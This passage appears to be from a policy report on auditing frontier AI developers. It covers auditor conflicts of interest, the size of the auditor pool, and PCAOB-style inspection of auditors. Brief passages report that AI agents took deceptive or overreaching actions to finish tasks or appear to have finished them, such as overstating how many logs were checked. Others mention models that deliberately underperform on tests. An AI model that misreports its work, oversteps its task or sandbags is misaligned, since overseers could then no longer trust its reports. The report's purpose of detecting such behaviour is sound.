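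The normal remedy for an auditor's financial stake in a developer is to sell it. But many frontier developers were private companies in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues note that this makes it difficult for former employees to sell at short notice. Private companies usually restrict who may buy their shares and when. A developer may therefore control when a former employee who now audits it can turn a large part of their savings into cash.

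OpenAI's exit terms show how much control a company can have over former staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company's exit documents let it cancel vested equity if a leaver refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and it dropped the terms. A former employee still bound by such a promise could not properly work on an audit of the company, so an audit firm should ask to see any exit agreement before it assigns the person.

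Some arrangements can help someone whose shares are stuck:

- **Sale at the next opportunity.** The tester commits in writing to sell everything in the next sale the company permits, and stays off its audits until then.
- **An irrevocable gift to charity.** This removes the financial interest if the company allows the transfer, but few people will give up a large part of their wealth to take an audit job.
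- **A fixed-price contract.** An outside investor pays a set sum now and takes any later gain or loss. The company's rules may forbid it, and the investor must have no influence over the audit.

A blind trust, in which a trustee manages assets without telling the owner what they are, is much less useful here because the tester knows which shares went in and that the trustee can't easily sell them.

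### Designing the waiting periods

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. Charnock and colleagues include evaluator independence among the terms to settle in advance. Four of the second paper's eight authors also contributed to the first, so the papers' agreement shouldn't count as two separate opinions.

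| Remedy | Main benefit | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before joining an audited developer | Makes a favour worth less | Job talks during the audit |
| Wait before auditing a former employer | Lets friendships and inside commitments fade | Shares, and pride in past work |
| Recusal from decisions on one developer | Keeps the person available for other audits | Colleagues may go easy on a friend's old team |
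| Sale of shares | Removes the financial stake | Loyalty, or hope of going back |
| Public register | Lets outsiders see the ties | The ties themselves |
| Narrow technical role | Keeps useful knowledge in the audit | The lead may simply accept the expert's view |

A mandatory wait before joining the developer has to influence testers before they leave, because that is when Cornaggia and Lourie both found bias. Suppose a tester could earn $400,000 a year more at the developer and expected to stay three years, for a total gain of $1.2 million. If a lenient report raised the chance of an offer by five percentage points, it would be worth $60,000 to the tester. A one-year wait that cut the expected stay to two years would reduce this to $40,000. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a one-year wait would only reduce the temptation, unless the developer was unwilling to hold the job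 open.

The rule therefore needs to apply as soon as job talks begin. A tester should report any approach from a developer immediately and stop work on its audit, even if they later turn the offer down. US law also requires a credit rating agency to review an analyst's recent ratings of a company that later hires the analyst, and to correct them if necessary. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act also required agencies to disclose the names of analysts who left for companies they had covered, according to ProMarket. If a tester joins a developer within a year, a colleague could likewise recheck the tester's last report on it and publish any change.

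A ban on testers joining developers should usually cover only the developers they have recently assessed. If there are six large developers, a tester who has worked on the audit of one could still join the other five, and so still has a reason to build a reputation for rigour. A tester who worked on audits of all six in the past year could join none of them, which amounts to the blanket ban that Kempf warned against. An audit firm can avoid this by assigning each tester to one or two developers at a time. Broader conflict rules can also drive out skilled people. The Cato Institute describes research in which the share of star analysts leaving investment banks rose from 5.1% to 11.8% after such rules took effect.

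A tester's signed promise not to join a developer may be worthless in California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, because the state generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a job. The Sarbanes-Oxley rule on staff moves puts the consequence on the audit firm instead, which temporarily loses the client. A similar AI rule should cover moves into the top posts in safety, security and model testing. It would also have to provide for a replacement auditor, or a developer could get rid of a firm it disliked by hiring one of its staff.

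The rule must also say what the former auditor may do in the new job. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined a law firm, a one-year rule barred him from personally appearing before the SEC for the firm's clients. POGO pointed out in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that he could still advise colleagues behind the scenes. A former AI auditor could help a developer just as much by telling its staff which logs the auditor's former employer never opens. The ban should therefore cover advice about the audit as well as meetings with the former employer.

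For auditors who used to work at a developer, the length of the cooling-off period matters less than what they assess. Two years would give friendships time to fade, and most of the systems they worked on might be out of use by then. But an engineer who designed a safeguard that is still in use should not assess it, however long ago they left the developer.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a very specific technical task where a long wait would exclude too many people. An engineer who left a developer six months ago might show the auditor where the training logs are kept and explain what normal entries look like. Someone else would choose the sample and decide whether a gap in the logs was serious. The audit report should name the engineer, the former employer and the task, and the lead auditor should record any advice the engineer gave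 outside that task.

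## Finding enough people who can do the work

Rules that bar people with conflicts of interest from an audit shrink an already very small pool of auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the field had a few hundred full-time staff. The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December.

### What a team has to know

An audit of a whole company needs at least five skills, which people mostly learn in different careers.

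| Skill | A question it answers | Where people usually learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Could the model help someone make a dangerous virus, and is it hiding any of its ability? | AI developers, specialist evaluators, universities |
| Large-scale computing | Do the server records account for all the computing time the company used? | AI developers, cloud companies |
| Identity and access systems | Which people and programs can switch off a safety filter? | Corporate IT, security firms |
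| Weight security | Could an employee copy the model without setting off an alarm? | Security teams at developers, banks and defence companies |
| Audit method | How many release decisions should the team sample, and what counts as proof? | Accounting and certification firms |

Some tests also need a subject expert, such as a virologist who can tell whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors.

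Few people combine these skills because the jobs that teach them rarely overlap. Learning how a training cluster with tens of thousands of chips works generally requires a job at a company that owns one. People with that experience may never have drawn an audit sample, and experienced accountants may never have seen a training log. Universities only partly solve this problem. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* says that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that academics often depend on companies for computing power.

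A team can have all five skills even if no single member has them all, but the lead auditor must know enough about each to connect the findings. A tester might report that a filter blocks every attack, while an access specialist reports that 40 engineers can turn it off. Both findings are correct, but neither specialist would necessarily see that the filter protects the company only while those engineers leave it on.

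The audit firm must also protect what it learns. METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Even so, a small evaluator has to hire security staff to defend itself as well as to work on its audits.

### Headcounts, budgets and pay

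METR's staff page listed 25 technical and seven operations staff in November 2026, in addition to its leadership and policy teams. In January of that year, Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research at about 15 to 20 people. A job advert on Welcome to the Jungle, *Research Scientist / Engineer, Apollo Research*, lists the organisation as having 21 to 100 employees, a range too wide to show how much it has grown. Apollo Research describes its team as fast-growing on its *We're hiring* page.

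The UK AI Security Institute is much larger, with 100 or more technical staff. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose predecessor Congress allowed no more than $10 million in 2024. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, former White House adviser Dean Ball doubts that the administration can soon produce a good safety standard, partly because it lacks staff with technical expertise.

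METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advert offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and more for exceptional candidates, and its *Careers* page describes METR's base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". But developers also give staff shares, which METR cannot do as a non-profit. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A tester who moved from METR to OpenAI for the same salary could therefore earn several times as much in total.

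Apollo offers £100,000 to £200,000 plus shares in the company, according to a machine-written summary of its advert on the Effective Altruism website. The shares may help Apollo keep people, but they also give testers a stake in the AI security product it is building, which would be awkward if a developer they were auditing might buy that product.

Governments pay less than developers. The UK institute advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 in 2025, and the normal ceiling on US federal salaries that year was $195,200. Some people will accept lower pay for the work or the access, but a government auditor with a mortgage in London or San Francisco has an obvious reason to consider a developer's offer.

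METR probably has more trouble finding people than money. If each employee cost $600,000 a year, including benefits and computing, the $71 million it raised in 2026 would pay for all 32 people named on its staff page for more than three years.

METR's output gives some idea of what a team of its size can do. Between January and early November 2026, its *Updates* page announced eight reviews or tests of individual developers' work, six of Anthropic's and two of OpenAI's. Each covered a model, all or part of a risk report, or a monitoring system. METR also assessed internal AI agents at four companies in one exercise. Narrow tests can go faster, and *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals* describes a job that involves running test campaigns every couple of weeks. None of this work was an audit of a whole company.

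### How many audits the pool could carry

A rough calculation can show whether the shortage matters. Apart from the UK institute's headcount, the figures in it are assumptions.

If "a few hundred" means 300 people, 180 of them might test models or examine systems, with the rest in management, policy and operations. Testers also have to do research and build new tests, so they might spend half their time on audits. At ten working months a year, they could supply 900 person-months of auditing annually (180 × ½ × 10).

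More than half of those 180 testers would be at the UK institute, which works for the British government, so an American developer can't count on hiring them as auditors. If 100 of them are unavailable, supply falls to 400 person-months.

A company-wide audit that tested for four threats might need the following work:

| Part of the audit | People | Months each | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
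| Testing for four threats, with 12 people on each | 48 | 1.5 | 72 |
| Computing, access and weight security | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Management and release decisions | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Lead auditor's team and the report | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | | | 120 |

Auditing the six companies in the White House accord once a year would take 720 person-months. Assessing them every six months, as the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest developers, would take 1,440.

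Some of the available people will own shares in a developer or have recently worked for one, but nobody has published the proportion. The next table shows how many company-wide audits would be possible each year if the rules barred different proportions of testers from every frontier audit.

| Testers barred | Whole pool | Without the UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 2.7 |
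| 40% | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 1.3 |

On these assumptions, private auditors could not give all six companies a full audit every year, even if nobody had a conflict of interest. The result is sensitive to the guesses. If the pool had grown to 450 people in the same proportions, and the UK institute had not grown, private auditors could do about seven audits a year. If testers spent only a quarter of their time on audits, every number in the table would halve.

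How a rule excludes people matters as much as how many have ties to developers. Suppose 40% of testers recently worked for a developer, but the rule keeps them off only that developer's audit. They can still audit the other five developers, so the pool loses very little capacity. Shares in a developer are a harder problem because they can also bias a tester's audit of its rivals. Helping testers sell their shares could therefore add more capacity than shortening the cooling-off period.

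Light audits are much more manageable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an assessment window of only one month for all four companies, although preparing and writing the report took longer. If a light audit of one company took 12 person-months, auditing all six would take 72. Private auditors could do that even if the rules barred 60% of them. Brundage and colleagues likewise think that broad coverage is probably achievable at the lower assurance levels, but that outside organisations could not immediately meet demand if every company wanted the highest. The companies that hire auditors this December will probably get light audits, even if their announcements describe them differently.

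### What happened when other audit duties outran supply

Europe's medical-device rules show how a shortage can delay a reform. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national government has approved. A 2017 law made the requirements stricter and made every notified body apply for approval again, which reduced the number of certifiers just as their work increased.

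By October 2022, according to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new law and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The notified bodies were only partly to blame for the backlog, because many manufacturers had applied late or sent incomplete files. Most certificates under the old rules would expire by May 2024, and the EU feared that hospitals would lose devices they needed. In March 2023 it extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. The extension kept useful products on sale, but under approvals from the weaker system the law was meant to replace.

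The shortage lowered the quality of the first audits of American companies' internal financial controls, though the audits went ahead on time for most large companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required these audits, starting with financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. In a review of the first year, the PCAOB reported that audit firms had too little time and too few staff with experience of testing controls. Many auditors ran the new audit separately from the audit of the financial statements and spent effort on controls that mattered little. Inexperienced staff may test everything because they can't tell which controls are important.

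Regulators gave some mid-sized companies an extra 45 days and repeatedly postponed the duty for the smallest, which Congress permanently exempted in 2010. A temporary delay can therefore become permanent, especially when the companies that benefit lobby to keep it.

BF Borgers, a Colorado accounting firm, took on far more work than it could do properly. In May 2024 the SEC found that the firm's deficient audits and reviews had affected more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023, or about 50 a month. Over that period, 369 clients used the firm's work in their filings, and at least 75% of those filings relied on work that broke the PCAOB's standards. According to the SEC, staff copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place.

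The BF Borgers case shows that a firm can produce many plausible reports without doing the work behind them. A shortage of accountants doesn't excuse or fully explain the firm's choice to cheat. When the SEC barred the firm, all its clients had to find new auditors at once.

Anyone hiring an AI auditor can ask how many audits the lead is running, which named people will do the testing, and how many hours each will spend. A bid that promises a company-wide audit with 10 person-months of work should raise doubts. The final report should state the hours each person actually worked, because an auditor may win a contract by naming its best testers and then send junior staff.

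### Whether an auditor could also build the model

*The Auditor*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, argues that the shortage is unavoidable because in AI "the competence to verify is the competence to produce". An accountant can examine a bank without knowing how to run one, but in this view, anyone who can judge a frontier model's safeguards could also work for the company that made it, and probably once did. The post contrasts this with drug regulation, where reviewers could also work in industry but regulators can recruit from tens of thousands of trained specialists.

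The claim is too strong as a statement about ability. A biologist who can tell whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus may not know how to train a model. Finding a hole in a monitoring system is also much easier than building the system. METR's March 2026 test inside Anthropic took one staff member three weeks, whereas developing a frontier model takes large teams and an enormous computing budget.

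Much of an audit doesn't involve judging models. An experienced controls auditor can check whether a promised test took place before release, whether the right manager approved it, and whether former employees still have access to the weights. Stein and colleagues consider governance and security audits relatively mature in other industries, and model testing much less so. Desai says that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of a system. Desai's firm sells assurance, but dividing the work this way is sensible.

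A controls auditor can confirm that a developer ran its test for biological risks on 3 March and that the model passed. Only someone who understands model testing can tell whether the test was too easy, or whether the model deliberately did badly. If the controls auditor works alone, the developer may get a clean report because it ran the test properly, even if the test was useless.

In the 120-person-month example, people from other professions, with some training in how AI companies work, could do the 33 person-months of work on security and management decisions. The other 87 would still need frontier specialists. The blog post is right on one important point, that developers also want to hire these specialists, even if few of them could build a model by themselves.

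### Ways to enlarge the pool

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the size of some remedies. The figures below are for private auditors, before any exclusions for conflicts of interest.

| Change | Company-wide audits a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.3 |
| Other trades do the security and management work | 4.6 |
| AI tools halve the time spent on model testing | 4.8 |
| 100 academics each work on audits for two months | 5.0 |
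| All three changes | 11.8 |

With all three remedies, private auditors could do almost two audits a year for each of six companies, and no single remedy comes close to that. If conflict rules then barred 40% of the existing private testers but none of the academics, the total would fall from almost 12 audits a year to 8.6.

#### Consortia and secondments

In a consortium, several organisations share one audit. A large accounting firm might examine management decisions while METR tests for loss of control and SecureBio for biological risks. This lets each specialist work on the part they know and brings in people from other trades, though it doesn't create any new experts. Brundage and colleagues warn that it can become unclear who is responsible, and want a lead auditor to be accountable for the whole audit. The contract should also specify who examines anything that falls between two firms'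 parts, such as a biological test run on the wrong version of the model.

METR, SecureBio and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate on standards. If they agreed on common contract terms and evidence formats, each new consortium would have less to negotiate.

A secondment lends someone to an auditor for a few months. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with agreements that let the bodies appoint them quickly. Brundage and colleagues see academics as especially promising because many have the technical skills and could use the extra income. The 100 academics in the table would give audits half as much labour again as the existing private testers do, although newcomers would be slower at first.

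Secondees can also have conflicts of interest. A researcher whose laboratory gets free computing from Google should not audit Google, and a student who hopes to work at Anthropic has much the same conflict as a tester who does. An engineer on loan from a rival developer may understand the systems best, but would return to an employer that could benefit from what they had seen. University and government staff with no ties to the developer are safer choices.

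#### Training and keeping people

METR hired researchers from leading PhD programmes and gave full-time jobs to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Contract work is a good way to test someone's work before trusting them with a developer's secrets. But contractors who join METR full-time may no longer be available to other evaluators, so hiring them adds less to the field than teaching newcomers does.

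Training takes time from the people who are already scarce. If 20 trainees each need a tenth of an experienced tester's time, together they take up the full time of two testers before they contribute much. Departures can cancel out the gain. If a fifth of the 80 private testers left each year to work for developers, the field would need 16 replacements a year to stay the same size, and the replacements would start with less experience than the people who left.

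The best training is probably supervised work on a real audit, followed by responsibility for a small part of the next one. Funders could pay evaluators to employ more people than they immediately need. Donors may dislike paying for spare staff, but an evaluator with none can't replace a tester who has to leave an audit because of a job offer. Stein and colleagues recommend similar spare capacity in public bodies, so that they can cope with a surge in demand.

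#### Accrediting individuals

A buyer who doesn't understand model testing has trouble telling an expert from a confident beginner. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit method and ethics, with further certificates in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends a skills framework, regular competence checks and public registers.

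Accreditation makes it easier for a consortium to borrow people from several firms, but introducing it too quickly could shrink the pool of auditors, as Europe's reapproval of device certifiers shrank theirs. A written exam could go out of date within months, and people who pass exams aren't necessarily good at finding hidden problems. It would be better to give candidates a working system with several planted faults and assess what they find and how they record it. The faults would have to be changed often, and for the first few years the examiners would come from the same small group of experts.

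#### Phasing in the duties

If six companies all want a full audit in the same four months, auditors need 180 people working full-time. That would take every tester in the pool, including the UK institute's, and leave nobody to do research. Spreading the same audits over ten working months would need only 72 people at a time. A regulator could do this by giving each developer a different due date.

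It could also begin with light audits and then add security, management decisions and more of the model testing over two or three years. The last stages might never take effect, as happened with internal-control audits of the smallest American companies. A law should therefore give each stage a starting date and require officials to publish their reasons for any delay. Brundage and colleagues want public reports on audit capacity at least every quarter, which would help officials judge whether the dates are realistic.

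A register showing which auditors have time available would also help officials check a developer's claim, under the European Code of Practice, that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

#### AI tools and less wasted time

AI agents can already do some audit work. METR's *Progress Report* found that where results are easy to check, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary thinks. An auditor could therefore use agents to rerun tests, search access logs and compare hundreds of release records with the company's policy. People should still judge where a dishonest manager might hide something.

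Agents also need supervision. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. An agent that reported checking 10,000 log entries might have checked only 200. The auditor could test this by planting a few false entries and seeing whether the agent found them.

The best models come from the companies under audit. An auditor using Claude to examine Anthropic would have trouble persuading outsiders that the result was independent, so it should use a model from another developer, or two models from different developers, and disclose which. It would also need somewhere secure to run them, since a developer won't want its internal records sent to a competitor.

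Shared software can also save time. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests, for others to use, including at least one government unit. Developers could save auditors even more time by fixing their own systems. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators struggling with strict usage limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and models that change partway through an evaluation. If reliable access saved a tenth of the testing time, a company-wide audit would need about seven fewer person-months. An access agreement should therefore guarantee a stable model, enough computing time and an engineer who can fix faults the same day.

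#### Internal auditors and accounting bodies

A developer's own internal auditors can save outsiders time by keeping records in order and testing routine controls throughout the year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes the option of having a chief audit executive inside the company work with outside specialists. That could make the company safer, but specialists who later joined its external audit would be reviewing their own work. Hiring several of the best testers this way could also leave the external auditor with a weaker team. The external auditor should repeat a sample of the internal tests, since the people who ran them work for the company.

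Accountants have begun to enter AI assurance through their professional bodies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) have announced a joint offering, which Desai calls promising. It combines a SOC 2 examination, a widely used check of a company's security, confidentiality and other controls, with certification of AI agents under AIUC's standard. The agents repeat technical testing every quarter.

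The accountants contribute many staff who know how to collect evidence, and AIUC contributes tests that most accountants couldn't design. But AIUC has a commercial interest in wider use of its standard, and the product mainly suits businesses that want to show customers their AI agents are safe to use. The product wouldn't by itself reveal whether a frontier developer had skipped a biological test or whether an employee could copy the weights. A frontier developer could reasonably use accountants trained this way for the controls part of its audit if the lead auditor has enough model testers for the rest.

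## Inspecting and disciplining the auditors

An audit firm with enough specialists can still do careless or timid work, and readers of its report usually can't tell. The PCAOB checks for this among auditors of US listed companies by reviewing a sample of their finished audits. Several proposals would set up a similar system for frontier AI audits.

### How the PCAOB inspects an audit firm

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and generally at least once every three years if it audits fewer. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set out the steps:

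1. Inspectors choose which audits to examine, and which parts of each. They pick most of them for their risk and some at random. The firm has no say.
2. They read the audit team's working papers on those parts and interview the team.
3. If something looks deficient, they discuss it with the firm. If they still think so afterwards, they send a written comment form, which the firm may answer.
4. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to contest it before the board. Once the board has approved the final version, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review it.
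5. The board publishes Part I of the report. Part I.A covers audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion, Part I.B covers other breaches of auditing rules, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of independence rules. The audited companies appear only as "Issuer A" and so on.
6. The board withholds Part II, which criticises the firm's quality control. If the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, the public never sees them.

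Quality control includes how the firm accepts clients and how it pays and promotes its partners. Inspectors look for signs that the firm rewards partners more for winning business than for auditing well. Few other checks address the pressure on an individual partner, such as David Duncan at Andersen.

The year of secrecy gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but it also hides a firm's general weaknesses from its clients. In March 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released withheld pages from an earlier report on one firm because the firm had not addressed the criticisms in time.

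An inspection finding does not by itself establish a violation, but inspectors can refer serious cases to the PCAOB's enforcement staff or to the SEC, who investigate separately. The board can then fine the firm, bar individual partners, or revoke the firm's registration, which ends its work for listed companies.

Inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the company has published. They can't question the company's managers or examine its books. An inspector of AI audits could have even less evidence, because the Illinois Act lets developers restrict what auditors copy or take away. Any law that creates such an inspector should also require the developer to preserve the evidence its auditor saw and let the inspector see it on site.

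### Reading the deficiency rates

The usual measure of a firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits that appear in Part I.A. The latest figures came out on 13 August 2026, and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) compares them with those for earlier years.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
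| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Four largest firms together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates don't measure the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors tend to choose riskier audits. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) reports that, of the 64 KPMG audits inspected, inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. All eight deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk.

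Twelve audits without a deficiency are too few to show that KPMG's ordinary audits are sound. If 22% of all its audits were deficient, a random sample of twelve would still contain no deficient ones about one time in twenty. In 2023, the deficiency rate was about the same for audits that inspectors had not chosen for risk (4 of 15) as for the others (11 of 43).

The deficiency rate can also change because inspectors pick a different mix of audits, even if the auditors' work stays the same. Suppose 20% of a hypothetical firm's high-risk audits and 4% of its ordinary ones are deficient. If inspectors pick 48 high-risk and 16 ordinary audits, they should find about 16% deficient. If they pick 32 of each the next year, the rate falls to 12%. If high-risk audits make up a fifth of the firm's work, about 7% of all its audits are deficient in both years.

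A deficiency also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. None of the eight KPMG cases led to restated accounts or a withdrawn opinion.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of a fall as large as the one to 8% in 2025 happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The four reports carried dates up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all carried the same date, and the post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the PCAOB to drop findings. It says this is speculation, since the law keeps exchanges between firms and the PCAOB secret.

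Other evidence is relevant but inconclusive. KPMG's split between risk-based and random selections was the same in 2024 and 2025, so it can't explain the firm's improvement. Audit regulators worldwide reported findings in 35% of inspected audits in 2025, up from 34%, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, which suggests that the American improvement was not part of a general trend. But the rate for the four largest firms has jumped before. It was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and then rose to 26% in 2022, though auditors probably didn't get that much worse in a year either.

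An overseer of AI auditors could avoid some of this confusion by reporting its random selections separately and saying how many draft findings it dropped after firms objected. Until such an overseer exists, a developer's board can ask its auditor for the draft and final versions of any outside review of the auditor's work. The blog post recommends that audit committees make the same request of their auditors.

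### Whether inspection changes what auditors do

The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of a company listed in the United States, including foreign auditors, but some governments have refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors open to inspection with those shielded by these refusals. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed less sign of manipulation. The two groups did not observably differ before inspections began.

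This is good evidence because it reduces the chance that the countries that refused simply had worse auditors from the start. Governments did not refuse at random, though, and other things may have changed in those countries over the same years. The improvement also seems to spread beyond the clients that inspectors care about. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examined companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB, and found that their audits also improved after their auditors' first inspection.

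Inspection may also drive out bad firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reform. Those that left had more often avoided reviews by other accountants or broken PCAOB rules, and their replacements were more likely to warn that a client might fail. Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, found instead that the small firms that left were no worse than the small firms that replaced them, judged by clients' accruals and later corrections to their accounts.

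Both findings could be true if the firms that left were bad at following rules but their clients' accounts were no less reliable. The accounting market could lose 600 small firms and still function, but if frontier AI had only three capable auditors, losing even one would be a serious loss.

The most direct evidence comes from audits of companies' internal controls, in which an auditor issues an adverse opinion to tell investors that the controls have a serious weakness. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) compared firms over time and with one another, and found that auditors issued more adverse opinions after inspectors had reported more deficiencies in their work. The 2015 draft of the study found that the extra adverse opinions went to companies that deserved them, which suggests that the auditors were not just protecting themselves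 by criticising everybody. Audit fees also rose.

Auditors may save their effort for the audits they expect someone to inspect. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* studied the checks that audit firms run on their own teams, which are often predictable. Teams worked harder on audits that their firm later inspected, and there is some evidence that the clients' accounts improved that year. Teams that got a good rating then went back to their old level of effort, while those that got a bad one worked harder in later years. An overseer of AI auditors should therefore keep secret which audits it will inspect until they are finished, and should sometimes reinspect a firm that has just done well.

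Cheating on training exams shows how much inspection can miss. KPMG's $50 million penalty in 2019 covered such cheating, but the practice continued elsewhere. In June 2022 Ernst & Young paid the SEC $100 million, then the agency's largest penalty against an audit firm. The firm admitted that staff had shared answers to ethics exams between 2017 and 2021, and that it had let the SEC believe it had no current problem when it had just received a tip about one. In April 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million because hundreds of staff had cheated over five years and the firm had misled investigators about what it knew.

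In both later cases, a report from inside the firm played an important part. Inspectors who read working papers are unlikely to notice that the people who wrote them had copied answers on their ethics exams. A body overseeing AI auditors would therefore need both inspectors and a protected channel for audit firm staff to report misconduct.

### How an overseer can lose its strength

The PCAOB has been under attack for the past two years. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which appoints the board, then replaced all but one of its members. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. It had finished most of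 the 37 cases before its chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July.

The board's budget has also shrunk. The SEC approved a 9.4% cut to the 2026 budget and cuts to board members' salaries, according to Law360's *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries*. That left $362.1 million, the amount the PCAOB (2025) had proposed. Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board has since approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval.

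In June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed dropping a requirement, adopted two years earlier, that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). A law firm wrote in July that "there has never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

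The PCAOB is still working, however, and its recent changes are mixed. It created five specialist enforcement units in November, as Prickett (2026) reported in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants a permanent programme for inspecting audits of brokerage firms. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they chose, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, a board member promised to look more at firms' quality-control systems and to concentrate enforcement on violations that put investors at risk. That is a defensible way to spend a smaller budget, but it gives less attention to bad audits that have not yet hurt anyone, which an AI overseer would most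 need to catch.

The levy on listed companies keeps the PCAOB from depending on the firms it inspects for money, but the SEC still approves its budget and chooses its board. Congress originally allowed the SEC to remove board members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010. A law creating an AI overseer could still set a minimum budget by formula, require inspections, and oblige any official who overturns a finding to publish the reasons. An official could not quietly set these requirements aside, although a later Congress could repeal them.

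### Building an overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Under their proposal, government would give final approval to the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Because it would be private, it could hire staff and change its methods faster than a government agency. They also suggest that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay now for public assessments of auditors' work, which could start without a new law. Money from AI companies would need the same safeguards as money for the audits themselves.

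Inspectors need standards to judge auditors against, and AI auditing has few. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, quotes several practitioners. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, says that clients help to define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". Shea Brown, whose firm BABL AI audits AI systems, calls the field "the Wild West". Most of the work these practitioners describe concerns business software, but audits of frontier developers face the same problem. If the auditor and the client agree the criteria between them, an inspector can only check whether the auditor met a target that the client helped to set.

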